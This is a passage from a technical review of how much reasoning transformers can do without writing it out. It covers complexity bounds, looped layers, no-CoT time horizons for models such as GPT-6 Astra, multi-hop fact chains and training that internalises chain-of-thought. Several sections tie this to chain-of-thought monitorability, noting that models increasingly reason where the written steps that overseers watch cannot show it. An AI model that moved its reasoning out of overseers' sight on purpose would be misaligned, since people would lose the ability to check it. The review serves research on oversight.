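The same doubling idea works for networks of one-way links. Once the model has worked out which nodes are within four steps of each other, it can find those within eight by looking for a node halfway. With 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, a transformer can decide whether a path leads from one given node to another in an n-node network. A 32-layer model could therefore handle 128 nodes. With 80 layers the limit would be 2.1 billion nodes, which the paper suggests is practically no limit. But the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, which is about two million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. So padding can be useful if the depth grows too, although a real model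 would run out of columns long before it ran out of layers.

To see whether training finds such methods, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 even shuffles. They recorded the longest stretch on which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line

layers = 4.8 × log₂(shuffles) − 15.8

so in practice each doubling cost 4.8 layers, close to the four in the theorem. If the line continued, 1,024 shuffles would take about 32 layers. The 45 layers of the construction are enough, but they may not be necessary.

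Width helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling the length of the vectors let the model track only about seven more shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of roughly 2¹⁴⁸ numbers to track 1,024 shuffles.

Both studies found that deeper models track more shuffles, but their counts differ. The eight-layer models that He and colleagues trained tracked about 110 shuffles, while the fitted line gives about 31 for that depth. The two teams measured success in slightly different ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the numbers depend heavily on training details. Neither study shows how many shuffles a commercial model could track.

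Some problems seem to have no parallel shortcut of this kind. Computing the output of a given circuit is one of the hardest problems in P, and most theorists think no circuit of logarithmic depth can do it, but a model can do it with a chain of thought of polynomial length. If the theorists are right, adding a few layers to a model cannot replace a long sequence of steps on such problems.

### Loops follow depth and written steps follow size

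Xu and Sato compare written steps with the two vector methods from the previous section, continuous thoughts and looped layers. They treat a problem as a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others. A model that writes can finish the calculations in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. Passing vectors lets a model do all the calculations at one level together, so the number of loops it needs is proportional to the network's depth. For the shuffles, that means about 1,024 written steps or about ten loops. If the calculations form a single chain, the two numbers are the same.

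They also prove that a model with (log n)ᵏ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve at a depth of (log n)ᵏ. For n = 1,024, that depth is 10, 100 or 1,000 levels for k = 1, 2 or 3. A model that writes the same number of steps instead can solve at most the problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof of this limit divides the chain into blocks of log n tokens and replaces each block with a fixed-depth circuit.

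These theorems let the vectors grow as a power of the input length, so that one vector can hold the results for a whole level, but the vectors in a real model have a fixed length. The theorems also count a loop and a written token as one step each, although a loop recomputes every column. Ten loops over 1,024 columns take 10,240 column passes, ten times as many as writing 1,024 tokens. Xu and Sato reply that the relevant measure is how long the user waits. Writing a token leaves much of the hardware idle while the model fetches stored keys and values, so they expect a loop to take about as long as writing a token.

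They trained small models of both kinds on four tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 elements of a non-solvable group | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Connections in a 32-node network | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
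| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The task in the first row is the same kind as the cups task. Merging 64 items in pairs takes six rounds, since log₂ 64 is 6, and the looped model's accuracy rose from near zero with four loops to perfect with six. But on connections and edit distance, written steps did best, given enough of them.

### What sampling adds

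Written steps have one advantage in theory that doesn't depend on how many there are. When a model samples its tokens, it makes random choices and then reads them back, so it can run a randomised algorithm.

Suppose a formula has 20 yes-or-no variables, and you want to know how many of the 1,048,576 ways of setting them make it true. A model could write down 1,000 random settings and check each one. If 240 make the formula true, the total is probably about 252,000. For formulas made of alternatives, such as "a and b, or c and not d", cleverer sampling methods stay accurate even when few settings make the formula true. Nobody knows an equally good deterministic method. Xu and Sato prove that a model that samples its written steps can approximate some quantities of this kind, while a model that loops without sampling can't.

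This advantage comes from the randomness of sampling and has little to do with the use of words. A model that always wrote the most probable token would lose it. A looped model could gain it if it received random numbers as input, and Geiping and colleagues' looped model, Huginn, already starts its loops from random numbers.

The proof also assumes that some quantities have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one. Many theorists conjecture instead that a deterministic program can replace any efficient randomised program with only a polynomial slowdown, in which case the advantage would vanish too. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of this for programs with very little memory, which *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes as a full derandomization of logarithmic space. The question is open for programs with more memory. The case for written text here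 is therefore weaker than the case for loops on parallel problems.

### Moving written steps into loops

In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (October 2026) construct a transformer that replaces written reasoning steps with hidden computation at a fixed rate. The model repeats its block of layers L times before each token, and each repetition carries out one step that an ordinary chain of thought would have written down. The model writes only every L-th result. In the cups example, a model with 32 loops per token could write 32 orders instead of 1,024.

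Attention reads only what the same layer stored. If the model produces a result in loop 2 and never writes it out, only loop 2 can fetch it from that column afterwards. Zhou and Lu therefore arrange the machine's memory in queues and choose the queue lengths so that whatever loop 2 stores is next needed in loop 2.

The worked example has a queue of seven symbols and three loops per token. The model writes its state after steps 6, 9 and 12, so the states after steps 7 and 8 never appear in the text. With L loops per token, the number of tokens and the stretch of text the model looks back over both shrink by a factor of about L.

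The total number of loops does not shrink, since the model with 32 loops per token still makes 1,024 updates one after another. These loops only move the steps from written text into hidden computation, whereas Xu and Sato's save time by working on many parts of a problem at once. But Zhou and Lu's model has the same number of weights and the same precision however long the input is.

The construction also requires the input to be loaded into the KV cache in a special arrangement beforehand. Zhou and Lu don't prove that reading a prompt in the normal way would produce this arrangement, or claim that a model could learn the method. But the construction does show that we can't always infer how many sequential steps a looped model took from the length of its transcript.

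### What nobody has proved

Most of the limits above depend on conjectures that theorists have believed for decades but have not been able to prove. A model with a polynomial-length chain of thought can solve exactly the problems in P, but this is more than it can do without writing only if TC⁰ is smaller than P. Likewise, the advantage of loops over written steps assumes that each class TCᵏ is larger than the one before it.

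AI systems have settled many old questions in this field in 2026, but they haven't separated TC0 from NC1. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the closest result, Anthropic's proof in late November that the permanent, a polynomial, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. That proof separates two classes of algebraic circuits.

The more famous question of whether P equals NP is also open. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that he now felt a proof that they differ was not far off. A week later, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A proof that P and NP differ would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1, and that separation still appears to be open in early December 2026.

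One version of the argument doesn't depend on a conjecture. If the numbers inside a fixed-depth transformer have a fixed number of bits, the transformer is limited to AC0, a smaller class than TC0 that has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't compute whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones. So such a transformer can't reliably determine which of two cups hides a ball after a long list of "swap" and "leave" instructions, but it can if it writes down the ball's position after each instruction. This version may be more relevant because real models use numbers with a fixed number of bits.

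### From theorems to trained models

All these limits apply as inputs grow without bound. For any fixed length, some depth is enough, and we can't tell from the theorems whether a 60-layer model will fail at 100 shuffles or at 100,000.

The positive results are weak in a different way, because they prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Multiplication is in TC0, yet without written steps, Zhu and colleagues' small model failed at it when the numbers had more than three digits. He and colleagues also trained transformers on a group of 60 elements for which a fixed-depth circuit can always get the right answer. Without a chain of thought, these models were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128 elements, because they had learned only the counting shortcut.

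Larger models failed much earlier. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the task in words, in which the model has to name which of 60 orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. The prompt included the result of every rotation from every orientation. With only four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time when it could write out its reasoning, but none of the models got above 3% when they had to answer immediately. They did equally badly when the rotations came from groups that shallow circuits can handle. Four look-ups in a row should fit easily into a model with dozens of layers, so circuit depth can't have caused the failures.

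## How much reasoning today's models do without writing

The theorems don't establish how much a particular model can do before it has to write. The Qwen3 models failed at four rotations in a row, so the practical limit may be far lower than a model's number of layers suggests. Researchers measure this limit either by how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do immediately, or by how many dependent steps the model can take before it answers.

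### Minutes of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to measure agents that can write as much as they like. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon applies the same measure to models that must answer immediately.

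Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, used fairly easy competition maths to estimate models' time horizon without written reasoning, which is the length of problem they can solve, measured by how long it takes a person. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt got the human times by asking Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, to estimate how long the median AIME entrant would take on each problem. If every estimate were twice the true time, the horizon would be twice too long but the doubling time would still be right. If the estimates were off by a larger factor on hard problems than on easy ones, both figures would be wrong.

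Ward, Gould and colleagues (June 2026) ran a much broader test in *Think Fast*, with 43 benchmarks, more than 30,000 questions and 14 models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The tasks include science exams, chess puzzles, sudoku, crosswords and looking for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work. The main estimate uses only tasks with one-token answers. That matters because a model that writes a program as its answer can store intermediate results in the program.

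To get a horizon from the scores, they fitted a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's success rate after a correction for lucky guesses, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p(t) is one half. Each benchmark gets equal weight, however many questions it has, and the method allows for uncertainty in the human times.

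GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, but this is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Measured by how much OpenAI's o3-mini writes to solve the same tasks, the horizon was about 1,500 reasoning tokens. The horizon doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

For models that write, METR found a doubling time of about seven months. Over two years, that is an elevenfold increase, compared with fourfold at the no-CoT rate. We should expect some gap, because a model that writes can take more steps by writing for longer, and developers have trained models to use long chains well. But the difference between the two rates is plausible rather than firmly established, because seven months (about 213 days) lies inside the no-CoT interval and METR's tasks were all software tasks.

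### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

*Think Fast* made a median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would be 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and within days the *Think Fast* team had run it on 37 of their benchmarks. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. They note that the UK AI Security Institute got 30 minutes from maths alone.

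If Astra's horizon is about 19 minutes, it is more than six times GPT-5.5's. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about two years and nine months.

However, the number depends heavily on tasks that Astra never attempted. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few tasks long enough to make it fail. On the real data, b is only 0.276, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about 17%. Because the curve is so flat, small changes in the scores can move the 50% point by hours. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, though they also tried other assumptions.

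| Data in the fit | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real benchmarks only | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One imaginary benchmark added, at 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three added, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten added, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

These horizons are medians over repeated resampling of the data. A single fit to all the real data gives 2.5 hours, and a single fit with the ten imaginary benchmarks gives the 19 minutes above.

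In the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a reader asked what evidence supported the assumed zeros. The team replied that the curve is also uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra does badly on some quite short tasks. A commenter agreed that the curve is wrong, but doubted that Astra would fail every task of two hours or more, and thought it might well complete half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The commenter would conclude only that the horizon, if Astra has one, is "somewhere north of 8 minutes".

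The table supports this more cautious conclusion. The lower end of the interval stays between 8 and 13 minutes under all four assumptions, while the upper end depends almost entirely on the imaginary tasks. The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time is also fairly stable, at 1 minute on the real data and 1.5 minutes with the ten imaginary tasks added. So Astra sometimes succeeds without writing on tasks that take people a long time, but it is reliable only on tasks that take them about a minute.

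The improvement itself is easier to establish than its size in minutes, because both models answered the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
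| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored an average of 19.5 percentage points higher across all 37. The two models weren't tested in exactly the same way. The team gave Astra a different instruction, to answer in "immediate-recall mode" without planning or checking, which helped to get answers without written reasoning. They also sampled one answer per question from Astra instead of eight. They don't think either change affects the analysis, and it would be surprising if a different instruction accounted for a rise from 1% to 55%.

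Horizons also differ widely between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. On the benchmarks for which the team could fit a separate curve, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage from an agent's actions. For benchmarks in the middle of that range, it was only a few minutes, though this excludes the benchmarks Astra had nearly solved.

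### Chains of remembered facts

Factual questions with several steps give a better idea of how many results a model can pass along internally, as long as it can't answer from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have read her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

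Using invented facts avoids the problem entirely, but it may make models look less capable than they are. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, but they could not combine two invented facts.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt used questions that combine real facts in ways that training text is unlikely to contain. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may recognise as a name for Andrew Johnson without a separate recall step.

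Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Meaningless filler tokens after the question raised these scores for Gemini and Opus. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%.

Gemini's scores are uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply to make the model answer directly, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. This unusual set-up may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text, which would have raised them.

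Models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer may do badly at first when asked to answer directly, for reasons unrelated to how much they can compute. On questions that ask for the sum of two remembered numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with a plain prompt and 84.7% when Greenblatt repeated the question five times. Scores measured without written reasoning therefore often underestimate what a model could do with a better prompt.

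Much of the difficulty in these chains comes from recalling the facts. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 followed two- and three-step chains perfectly and four-step chains more than 75% of the time, so it evidently had enough layers for chains of this length. When the facts are in its weights, the model also has to retrieve each one at the right layer, which was the problem when bridge entities appeared too late.

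After Astra's release, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani) tested whether the model had really improved at such chains or had trained on the test questions. Subramani wrote 24 new prompts and ran each one at least 20 times on both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra never did worse than Sol.

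One group of prompts starts with a city's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds a step by describing the city less directly than the row above.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
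| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Sol had trouble even with the shortest version, and Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew. The second and third rows are based on 50 attempts each, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle chains of four or five steps with some fairly obscure facts, and that Sol can handle two or three. This estimate is informal and based on a few prompts, but it is evidence against the idea that Astra's improvement comes from memorised answers, because the questions were new.

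### Tracing a path back through a graph

Questions about remembered facts test knowledge as well as sequential steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) removes the need for remembered facts by using star graphs, in which several branches of equal length start from one point. Suppose one branch runs from S through A and B to C, and another from S through D and E to F. The prompt gives all the links and names F as the target. The model has to give the first node on the way from S to F, which is D.

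Nothing near S distinguishes A from D, so the model has to work out which branch leads to F, for example by going back from F to E to D. Longer branches add links to trace but require no new facts or methods. Xu and colleagues count a branch of three nodes as three steps, although going back from F to D crosses only two links.

In this test, a model counts as capable at a given depth if it does detectably better than guessing with at least one of five numbers of branches. This is a lower threshold than the 50% success rate used to define a time horizon, but the models still met it only on short branches.

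| Model | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no worked examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models did much better on graphs with more branches but only slightly better on graphs with longer ones. Qwen2.5-7B had perfect accuracy on ten branches of three nodes, where the small transformer failed, but neither learned to solve branches of four nodes. Graph size didn't explain the failures, because the prompted models failed on some graphs with only 13 nodes in two long branches but solved larger graphs with short branches.

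Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and gave it only the final answer. Models trained on graphs of six or more steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on shallower graphs could sometimes solve test graphs of up to eight steps. Their layers could therefore carry out more steps than models learned to use when trained on the deeper graphs. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of shallow and deep graphs. The table therefore shows what these models learned to do without guidance on the steps, and a transformer may be able to do considerably more.

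The errors on longer branches suggest that the models followed the right method but stopped early. In 95% of its wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B named a node on the correct branch that was too far along. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward path, the models solved graphs of twenty steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

Xu and colleagues ran these tests before Astra existed, and Astra's results on other tasks suggest that seven is no longer the limit for the best models. Astra made no errors on the look-up chains in *Think Fast* with up to ten steps. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, though, because in a star graph the model also has to work out which branch matters.

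### Why minutes and steps come apart

A person who spends five seconds on each sum needs more than eight minutes to check a list of 100 simple additions for the one that is wrong. The checks don't depend on each other, so a transformer can do them at the same time in separate columns and then find the one that failed. Following ten links through a scrambled list, also at five seconds each, takes a person less than a minute. But each link depends on the one before it, so the ordinary method requires ten steps in a row.

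A person does one thing at a time, so the time they need grows with the total amount of work. For a transformer that answers immediately, the main limit is the longest chain of dependent steps, as in the five cups example, where 1,023 merges took only ten rounds.

This helps explain Astra's uneven results. A person looking for sabotage in a long record of actions spends much of the time reading, which a model does in parallel. In KenKen, one digit can determine several others, so the order of steps matters more. The time a person takes can also overstate the number of steps a model needs, because the person may spend half an hour deriving something the model learned in training.

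Subramani estimates that, puzzles aside, someone who knew the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra got wrong in under two minutes, far less than Astra's estimated horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. A similar mismatch appears in Greenblatt's tests, where models add numbers they remember. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of the sums right, but only 36% when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. Opus 4.5 fell from 85.7% to 7.3%. A person with a periodic table could do the extra look-up in a few seconds, but the model can't begin it until it has the sum.

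A 20-minute horizon is an average over tasks with very different structures, so a model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person could think through in 20 minutes. A different mixture of tasks would also give a different number. The chains of facts and links are the relevant measurements for the argument that long problems require writing. On these, the models tested before Astra managed two to seven steps, while Astra managed about five with remembered facts and at least ten with simple look-ups.

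### Where the improvement comes from

According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to greater general intelligence and rejects explanations based on recurrence or on training against the chain of thought. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. This makes sense because a model can't write notes before each prediction in pretraining, so it has to compute internally any result that would help it predict the next token.

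The trend extends beyond Astra. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Subramani objects that "more intelligent" doesn't explain how a model gets through more dependent steps, and suspects that looped layers give Astra several chances to retrieve each fact. The two explanations are compatible. Better pretraining could teach a model to use its existing layers more fully, which the star-graph results suggest is possible, and looping could give it more chances to use what it has learned.

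## Whether models can be trained to skip the written steps

A network can fail at a task because no setting of its weights would solve it, or because a suitable setting exists and training doesn't find it. Models that get only a few links into a star graph seem to fail for the second reason. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, found that fine-tuned models can carry out several times more unwritten steps than the results of answer-only training suggest. So a model might need written steps to learn a task but not to do it afterwards.

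### Why a right answer teaches so little

Learning theorists study this gap with parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A shallow circuit with majority gates can count the ones, so a model doesn't need many layers to represent the solution. To make the task hard to learn, theorists hide which bits matter. The input might have 64 bits, 32 of which determine the answer, and the model learns only from whole strings labelled "odd" or "even".

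A model that has found 31 of the 32 secret bits still does no better than guessing, because the missing bit is a one in half of all strings and reverses the answer in those cases. A model that has found only three of the bits gets the same score. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32 bits, and the score is no higher for wrong sets that are nearly right than for other wrong sets.

Models learn by gradient descent. The training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The list of calculated effects is the gradient, and it can lead the model to the secret set only if different secret sets produce different gradients. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, start from a known limit on that difference:

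variance of the gradient ≤ F² / N

The variance measures how much the gradient changes with the secret set, N is the number of possible sets, and F limits how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. With 1.8 × 10¹⁸ sets, the gradient typically varies by less than a billionth of F, so tiny errors in the calculation can hide the variation. This bound averages over all possible strings. Kim and Suzuki prove a weaker version for a limited number of examples.

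With written steps, the model first writes the parity of each pair of secret bits, which gives 16 parities. It then combines these into eight, four, two and finally one, making 31 steps, and training checks each of them. The first step depends on two of the 64 bits, so there are 2,016 possible pairs. The right pair always predicts the step correctly, while any other pair does so half the time, so the gradient clearly favours the right pair.

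Kim and Suzuki prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any secret set this way in a single update. Their proof relies on teacher forcing, where training supplies the correct earlier steps while the model learns a later one. In their experiments with 64-bit strings, a model trained only on answers settled on a value halfway between "odd" and "even" for every string, and extra layers didn't help. A model trained on the steps with teacher forcing solved the task. Without teacher forcing, errors in the early steps caused errors in later ones, and the model failed unless a filter held back each level of steps until the level below it worked.

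*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) had already proved a similar result for a simple recurrent network and extended it to every function in P. If the training data include the output of every gate in a circuit for the function, the network can learn it in a polynomial number of updates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn some of these functions from answers alone. Long chains can still be accurate because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 31 steps has a 0.1% error rate, the answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

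Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on 32-bit strings. It learned nothing in more than two million updates when trained on answers alone, but it learned the task easily when the training data also included the steps.

Parity is an extreme case, since most real tasks give a model some credit for being partly right. The difficulty also comes from the training method rather than the data, because standard algebra can recover the secret set by treating each labelled string as an equation. The number of strings this takes is roughly proportional to their length. Wies and colleagues note that their negative result for parity covers only gradient descent on the full data. Versions that use a few examples at a time can learn parity from specially designed starting weights.

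### Deleting the steps one at a time

If a model needs the written steps mainly for learning, it might be possible to remove them later. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) tried this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, using a method they call stepwise internalisation. They first trained a model to write out every step, then gradually deleted the steps as training continued.

For 12 × 34, the full chain gives the two partial products, 48 and 360. The model writes all numbers backwards, so the chain reads "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer "8 0 4". Deng and colleagues delete the first token of the chain and train the model to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3" and the answer. They then delete the next token, and carry on until the answer directly follows the question. After s deletions, training minimises

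loss = −log P( z_(s+1), …, z_m, y | x )

where x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the written tokens and y is the answer. In practice they deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can make accuracy collapse. To soften the change, they reset the optimiser's running statistics after each deletion, and about 2% of the time they deleted extra tokens ahead of schedule.

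The table shows how often GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, got the whole product right.

| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps, then gradual deletion | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The written reasoning steps for two nine-digit numbers take up 246 tokens. Without them, the model answered 11 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

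School-level word problems from GSM8K were much harder to internalise.

| Model | Answers only | Gradual deletion | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The two GPT-2 models kept more than 60% of the benefit of writing out the steps, Mistral kept 43% and Phi-3 only 7%. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) later applied gradual deletion to Qwen2.5-1.5B and got 34.0% on similar problems, compared with 34.1% for training on answers alone. The method transfers poorly from multiplication to word problems, perhaps because each word problem needs its own sequence of operations, whereas every multiplication follows the same procedure.

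The method is also fragile. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random seed, yet one succeeded and the other failed. Deleting 16 tokens per pass instead of eight prevented the model from learning seven-digit multiplication. Deleting from the end of the chain also worked much worse than deleting from the start. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the early steps across the columns of the question, while the last steps have only a few columns available. GPT-2 Small could not learn to skip the whole chain on 11-digit numbers, but with part of the chain left in place, it got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out the full chain.

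### Inside a network that learned to multiply

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a model does in place of the deleted steps. The researchers used gradual deletion to train a network with only two layers and four attention heads per layer. It got every four-digit multiplication in the test right, while a network with the same design trained on answers alone got fewer than 1% right.

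The middle digits of a product are the difficult ones. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call those of the two factors a_i and b_j. Digit k of the product comes from a running total:

ĉ_k = (sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer and the rest is carried to the left. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the products for digit 3 (counting from 0 on the right) add up to 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48. Adding a carry of 1 gives 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The carry of 1 depends on six other products, so this digit depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products.

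In the successful network, each first-layer attention head reads one digit from each factor and stores information about their product in the current column. The second layer then retrieves the products needed for each answer digit from earlier columns. Bai and colleagues could also calculate the running total from the hidden state with a linear formula, which worked much less well on the network that failed.

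The network learned a different method from the one in the written chain. It computes many products in parallel and combines them as needed, whereas the chain multiplied one row at a time and added each row to a running sum. The network still writes the answer one digit at a time from the right, so it makes eight passes in all.

The network trained on answers alone soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. Those four digits were eventually the only source of error, so the whole gradient came from them, yet the error stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights helps, and had not learned to combine digits from distant positions. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

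To test this explanation, they went back to training the two-layer network on answers and added a second objective. A linear formula had to predict the running total from the output of two second-layer attention heads:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × average of (predicted ĉ_k − true ĉ_k)²

The constant λ sets the weight of the hint. With the hint, the network reached 99% accuracy without training on written chains, so two layers were already enough. But the method requires knowing in advance which intermediate value to supply, and this one is useful only for multiplication.

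Answer-only training can do better under other conditions. Deng and Bai both cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% accuracy on four-digit multiplication without written steps. Deng also cites work in which GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. Like written steps, short problems may help because a model can get them right before it has learned the whole procedure.

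*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line. When the products of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. The objection is fair for multiplication, but a language model has to take its input as a line of tokens.

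### What the model learns in place of the steps

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that gradual deletion can teach a transformer to find the parity of a secret set of bits in one forward pass. They delete a whole level of the tree of parities at a time, so a set of 32 bits takes five stages instead of 31. The model needs five layers, one for each level, and blank tokens replace the deleted steps to give it columns in which to compute them. The number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the string. However, the proof uses a simplified transformer whose attention mask already encodes the levels of the tree, so the model doesn't have to learn that structure.

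Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied what models learn in practice on state-tracking tasks like the five cups. Most of the tasks were counters that add up numbers and return to zero at some limit. With the number of parameters held fixed, wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones. This suggests that they learned parallel shortcuts, because extra layers should have helped the most if the models had learned to do the written steps one at a time in successive layers.

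As Tsilivis and colleagues deleted more of the chain, accuracy fell on test sequences drawn from a different distribution, such as ones whose inputs had unusually high or low sums. So a model that learns these shortcuts can do well on familiar problems without its written steps, but lose some of the generality that the steps gave it.

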